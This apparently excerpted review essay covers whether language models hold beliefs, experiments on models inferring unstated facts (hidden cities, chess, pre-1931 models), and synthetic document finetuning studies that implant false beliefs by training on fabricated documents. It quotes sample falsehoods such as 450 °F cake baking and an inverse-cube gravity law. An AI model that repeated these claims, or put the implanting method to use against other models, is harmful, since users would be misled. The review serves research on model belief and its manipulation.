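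Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that text-only models have beliefs, but for a different reason. They point out that a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. Training adjusts a text-only model's internal states to help predict text, and by that standard a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. A model might predict best with a simplified and inaccurate picture of the world. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that the model's states aren't beliefs, although they may represent the world and may usually be accurate. They also don't think such a model has to be consistent, because it is trained to predict documents that contradict one another.

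One can reply that human brains evolved to help people survive and have children, not to find the truth, yet people have beliefs. A belief about where the river is helps mainly because it is right, and a state inside a model could work the same way. If the model predicts a bad geographer's mistakes by starting from the real capital, storing the wrong capital will make its predictions worse precisely because it is wrong. But in Williams's other example, where Poland has moved its capital and most people still write "Warsaw", an out-of-date state would predict the text well. Truth might therefore be the standard for some of a model's states but not for others.

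Hofweber and colleagues allow that a model may have beliefs if its developers train it to be truthful, connect it to the world through a camera, or deliberately choose true documents for its training. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same accurate encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free. Oddly, the last case implies that the first model might have beliefs and the second none, even though their parameters are identical. No probe could detect this difference, and both models could infer the same things about the encyclopedia's authors and the world they described.

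## Training on facts no document states and on false documents

If a model could learn only what its authors believed, it could not learn a fact that none of them knew. Researchers have tested this by training models on documents that each contain a small part of a fact, and by training them only on the work of weak or long-dead authors. They have also trained models on thousands of documents that make the same false claim.

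### An unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that gave only the distances and directions of "City 50337" from known cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. The city was Paris, but the documents never included its name.

A person could use these distances to find the city on a globe. Each distance puts the unnamed city on a circle around a known one. Two circles cross at no more than two points, and a third distance usually shows which is right. To make shortcuts harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them exactly to figures it remembered. The training data also described four other unnamed cities (São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with 5,045 statements about each of the five.

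The researchers then asked which city each code stood for, without showing the models any of the statements again or letting them reason step by step. Across ten training runs, the models named the right city 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five cities but not their codes would be right 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about the local food, giving the right option a probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

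The models still inferred the cities' locations only roughly. Their predictions of new distances were off by 283 km on average, more than the distance from Paris to Brussels. All five cities are very famous, which probably helped the models.

In another task, each document recorded flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so the model had to combine many examples. The models rarely stated the bias accurately, but their answers leaned toward the correct bias. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, the researchers could tell from the answers which of the two coins the model had trained on.

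The models did less well on other tasks. They could write code for simple functions such as x + 14 from pairs of inputs and outputs, but they struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When the data mixed two functions without naming either, they identified both functions more often than the baseline but did poorly.

When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements about cities in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. It had therefore probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling the statements and combining them when asked. But both models had already been through post-training, and each learned from a narrow set of purpose-made documents. In an ordinary corpus, the clues to a fact are scattered among millions of irrelevant pages. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the work to clues from different stages of training, so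 a model must use facts from earlier documents to explain later data.

All these inferences depend on accurate data. Random errors in the distances cancel out over thousands of statements. But if whoever compiled the statements had measured every distance from Brussels by mistake, a good learner would have named Brussels.

### Playing better than the players

Chess shows the same contrast between errors that cancel out and errors that don't. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the moves of online games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then had each model play at several temperatures against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it assigns to that move, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move.

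At temperatures near 0, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The models' ratings are only roughly comparable to the players', because the models were rated on games against a program and the players on games against people, but the first model's lead of almost 500 points over the players it was trained on is large.

Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation alone can't do this, if each of k players is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A perfect imitator then gives move y in position x the average of the players' probabilities,

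f(y | x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)].

The model's average result is therefore the average of the players' results, which can't be better than the best player's. Lowering the temperature changes this by making the model choose more often the moves that the players collectively favor.

Suppose ten players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and each makes a different blunder the other 60% of the time. A model trained on their games gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.06. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move as often as the players do, but at a temperature near 0 it plays it almost every time. If all ten players instead make the same blunder 60% of the time, the model at a temperature near 0 almost always makes that blunder and plays the position worse than any of them. A low temperature can help even if the players' errors aren't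 strictly independent, as long as no single error is more common than the best move.

The same reasoning applies to a single player who usually plays perfectly but sometimes moves at random. A model trained on this player's games can outplay the player, because no random mistake is as common as the best move.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 seems to have improved mainly by avoiding blunders. Lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. At the lower temperature, it still chose the move Stockfish rated best only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

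The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. If so, 1500 players have more of their weaknesses in common than 1000 players do. The players in the group rated up to 1500 did vary less in their choice of move in positions that came up often, but that measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

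Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors by always giving the most common answer is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. With ordinary text, the method also fails on popular myths. Like a trap that most players fall into, a myth can be the most common answer, and the model will then repeat it more reliably than people do.

A model could correct an error that all its authors share only if the documents also contained evidence against it. For example, astronomers believed for centuries that the planets' paths were built from circles, but they recorded the planets' positions accurately enough for Kepler to work out that the orbits were ellipses.

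### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Such text contains relevant evidence, since astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory.

Several groups have now built models that could be tested this way. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before Einstein's theory of special relativity. The largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on documents from before 1931. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, lists 260 billion tokens of training text. It also offers a modern model with the same design and amount of training computation, so that researchers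 can compare the two.

The developers measured how improbable short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. According to the announcement excerpt in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, the descriptions became more improbable for events after the model's cut-off date, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then the improbability levelled off. So talkie didn't predict these events well. The measure can't show exactly how badly it did, because a sentence about a transistor would be improbable to a model that had never seen the word, even if it had predicted a device of that kind.

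The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, published in spring 2026, describes whether such a model can anticipate later discoveries as an open question. Talkie's results on events therefore don't yet show whether a model can use the evidence in old documents to infer a theory that none of their authors had.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later text can leak into the training data through a misdated document or a modern preface. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie described Franklin Roosevelt as president from 1933 to 1937. It presented this as history, whereas a well-informed reader in 1930 might at most have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would win the next presidential election.

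*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a more systematic check. The researchers wrote a question about each of 2,344 historical events. They count a correct answer about an event before the cut-off as knowledge and one about a later event as leakage. Wrong answers about later events are evidence against leakage only if the model can answer the earlier questions, since a model that recalls nothing would also get the later ones wrong. The check would also count a correct prediction as a leak, which is a drawback for anyone interested in discovery.

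Names can help distinguish inference from leaked knowledge. A model might work out that a particle must exist, but it couldn't work out what physicists would later call it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) applies a similar rule to modern models. It counts an answer as leaked only if the answer contains a name that first appeared after the cut-off and that the model couldn't have invented independently. A correct prediction or a matching method isn't enough.

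Post-training can also leak later knowledge, since modern instructions and answers contain it. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the cut-off date to both stages of training, and screens out example conversations that require knowledge from 2000 or later. Talkie's chat version learned to follow instructions from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but another language model then judged its answers. If that judge was a modern model, its judgments could have introduced some later knowledge, so the version without post-training is safer to test.

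By 2026, the leading AI systems had proved theorems that no author knew, so a system that starts from human text can go beyond it. But the proofs don't show how much of this ability came from the text, because developers also train these systems on whether their solutions are correct, and the systems can try many approaches and check the results.

### Documents that agree on something false

The reverse test uses synthetic document finetuning, which Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a report from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers start with a detailed description of a world in which some false claim is true. From this description, a language model writes about 40,000 documents of many kinds, such as news articles and textbooks, that all take the claim for granted. The researchers then train a chatbot to predict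 these documents, as if they were part of its original training data.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how deeply models adopt such claims. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents asserting 24 false claims, usually one claim at a time, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the normal temperature is about 350 °F.

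A model that had only memorised the sentence might repeat it without ever applying it. The researchers therefore gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered but the question didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. The models generally applied the false claims, except for the most implausible ones.

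The trained models also defended most of the claims when challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had another model argue against them for four turns. When the researchers instead put a claim in an ordinary model's prompt, along with persuasive arguments, the model used it in the same kinds of task but often gave it up when challenged.

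Longer reasoning made little difference to Qwen3-32B, which was also trained on false documents. In one answer, it described 350 °F as common advice but still gave 450 °F. The model had kept the information about what other people say but no longer treated it as correct.

Ordinary truth probes classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. But the probes did the same for claims in a prompt, which the models abandoned easily, so this is weak evidence of belief. In a stricter test, the researchers then implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a single Llama 3.1 8B model. They trained a probe to tell true from false, including among the implanted claims, and tested it on topics it hadn't seen.

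| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
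| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The model may still believe a claim that the probe can detect. The false documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly relied on this difference.

For recent events, any reader could reasonably believe the false claims. If thousands of articles report that Indonesia withdrew its application and none deny it, nothing in the text would expose the error. The training also changed the chatbot's own answers. It repeated the claim that cakes need 450 °F in its replies as an assistant, although the documents were written as ordinary articles and the model could have learned only that certain authors believe this. This fits the idea that a model stores many facts once and uses them for every author it imitates.

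### Claims that clash with the rest of the corpus

Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The model then used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. Llama also solved problems with the false law but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

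False claims were generally harder to implant when they were less plausible to the original model. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to each claim before training predicted fairly well how far it would adopt the claim (r² near 0.6 on most tests). Training on 10,000 documents was usually enough for the more plausible claims, but adding more continued to help with obvious falsehoods.

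One explanation is that a false law of gravity conflicts with what the model has learned about tides, satellites and the length of the year. If so, the model can use facts from some documents to check claims in others, as it would need to do to avoid an error that authors share. A simpler explanation is that the original corpus states the inverse square law thousands of times, and the new documents have to outweigh those statements. The measure of plausibility can't distinguish these explanations, because both would lower the probability of the false claim.

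Another of Wang's false claims, that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is, would make a better test. Hardly any document denies this, because nobody would think to, but it conflicts with nearly every calculation in the corpus. If this claim proved much harder to implant than an equally unfamiliar one with few consequences, that would favour the first explanation.

How far a falsehood spreads to related beliefs seems to vary between models. According to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training changed a 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related ones didn't always change much.

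The variety of the documents also matters. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it answered direct questions about the claim just as well but applied the claim much less in other tasks. Replacing the invented experts and institutions that made the claim with famous ones, or removing them, had no clear effect, even though models can learn to discount a source that other documents contradict.

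Whether this amounts to belief depends on the test. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs that one can look up. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that an implanted belief can pass tests like these without guiding what the model learns from later training.

### Documents that state their premise

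Many ordinary documents, such as novels, are false on purpose. Models can usually identify Hogwarts as fictional, perhaps because other documents describe it as a school in a story. The false documents in these experiments had no such cues.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents that assumed false facts, each with a label stating the fact it assumed. They then put new false facts in the label. On simple questions, the model treated such a fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

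They compared this model with others, each trained on unlabelled documents about one false fact. To test whether the models could still tell real things from fictional ones, they asked each model "Is ___ real or fictional?" about 24 real and 24 fictional things, and measured the probability it gave to "real". Some of the fictional things were famous, like Hogwarts, and others were new, like a mineral called orrenite. The models trained on unlabelled documents largely lost this ability, while the model trained with labels kept most of it.

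This suggests that a model can learn to write within a false premise and still distinguish it from fact, provided the documents make the premise clear. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the model with labels also trained on some documents about true facts and on ordinary questions with the original model's answers. Either could have helped preserve the distinction.

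The damage to the other models was also uneven. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that identifies which words a model's activations point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" while the model processed answers based on a false fact. In a model trained on unlabelled documents, these words still appeared for other false facts, but not for the one it was trained on. The model could therefore still recognise other falsehoods, though it had become worse at answering whether things exist.
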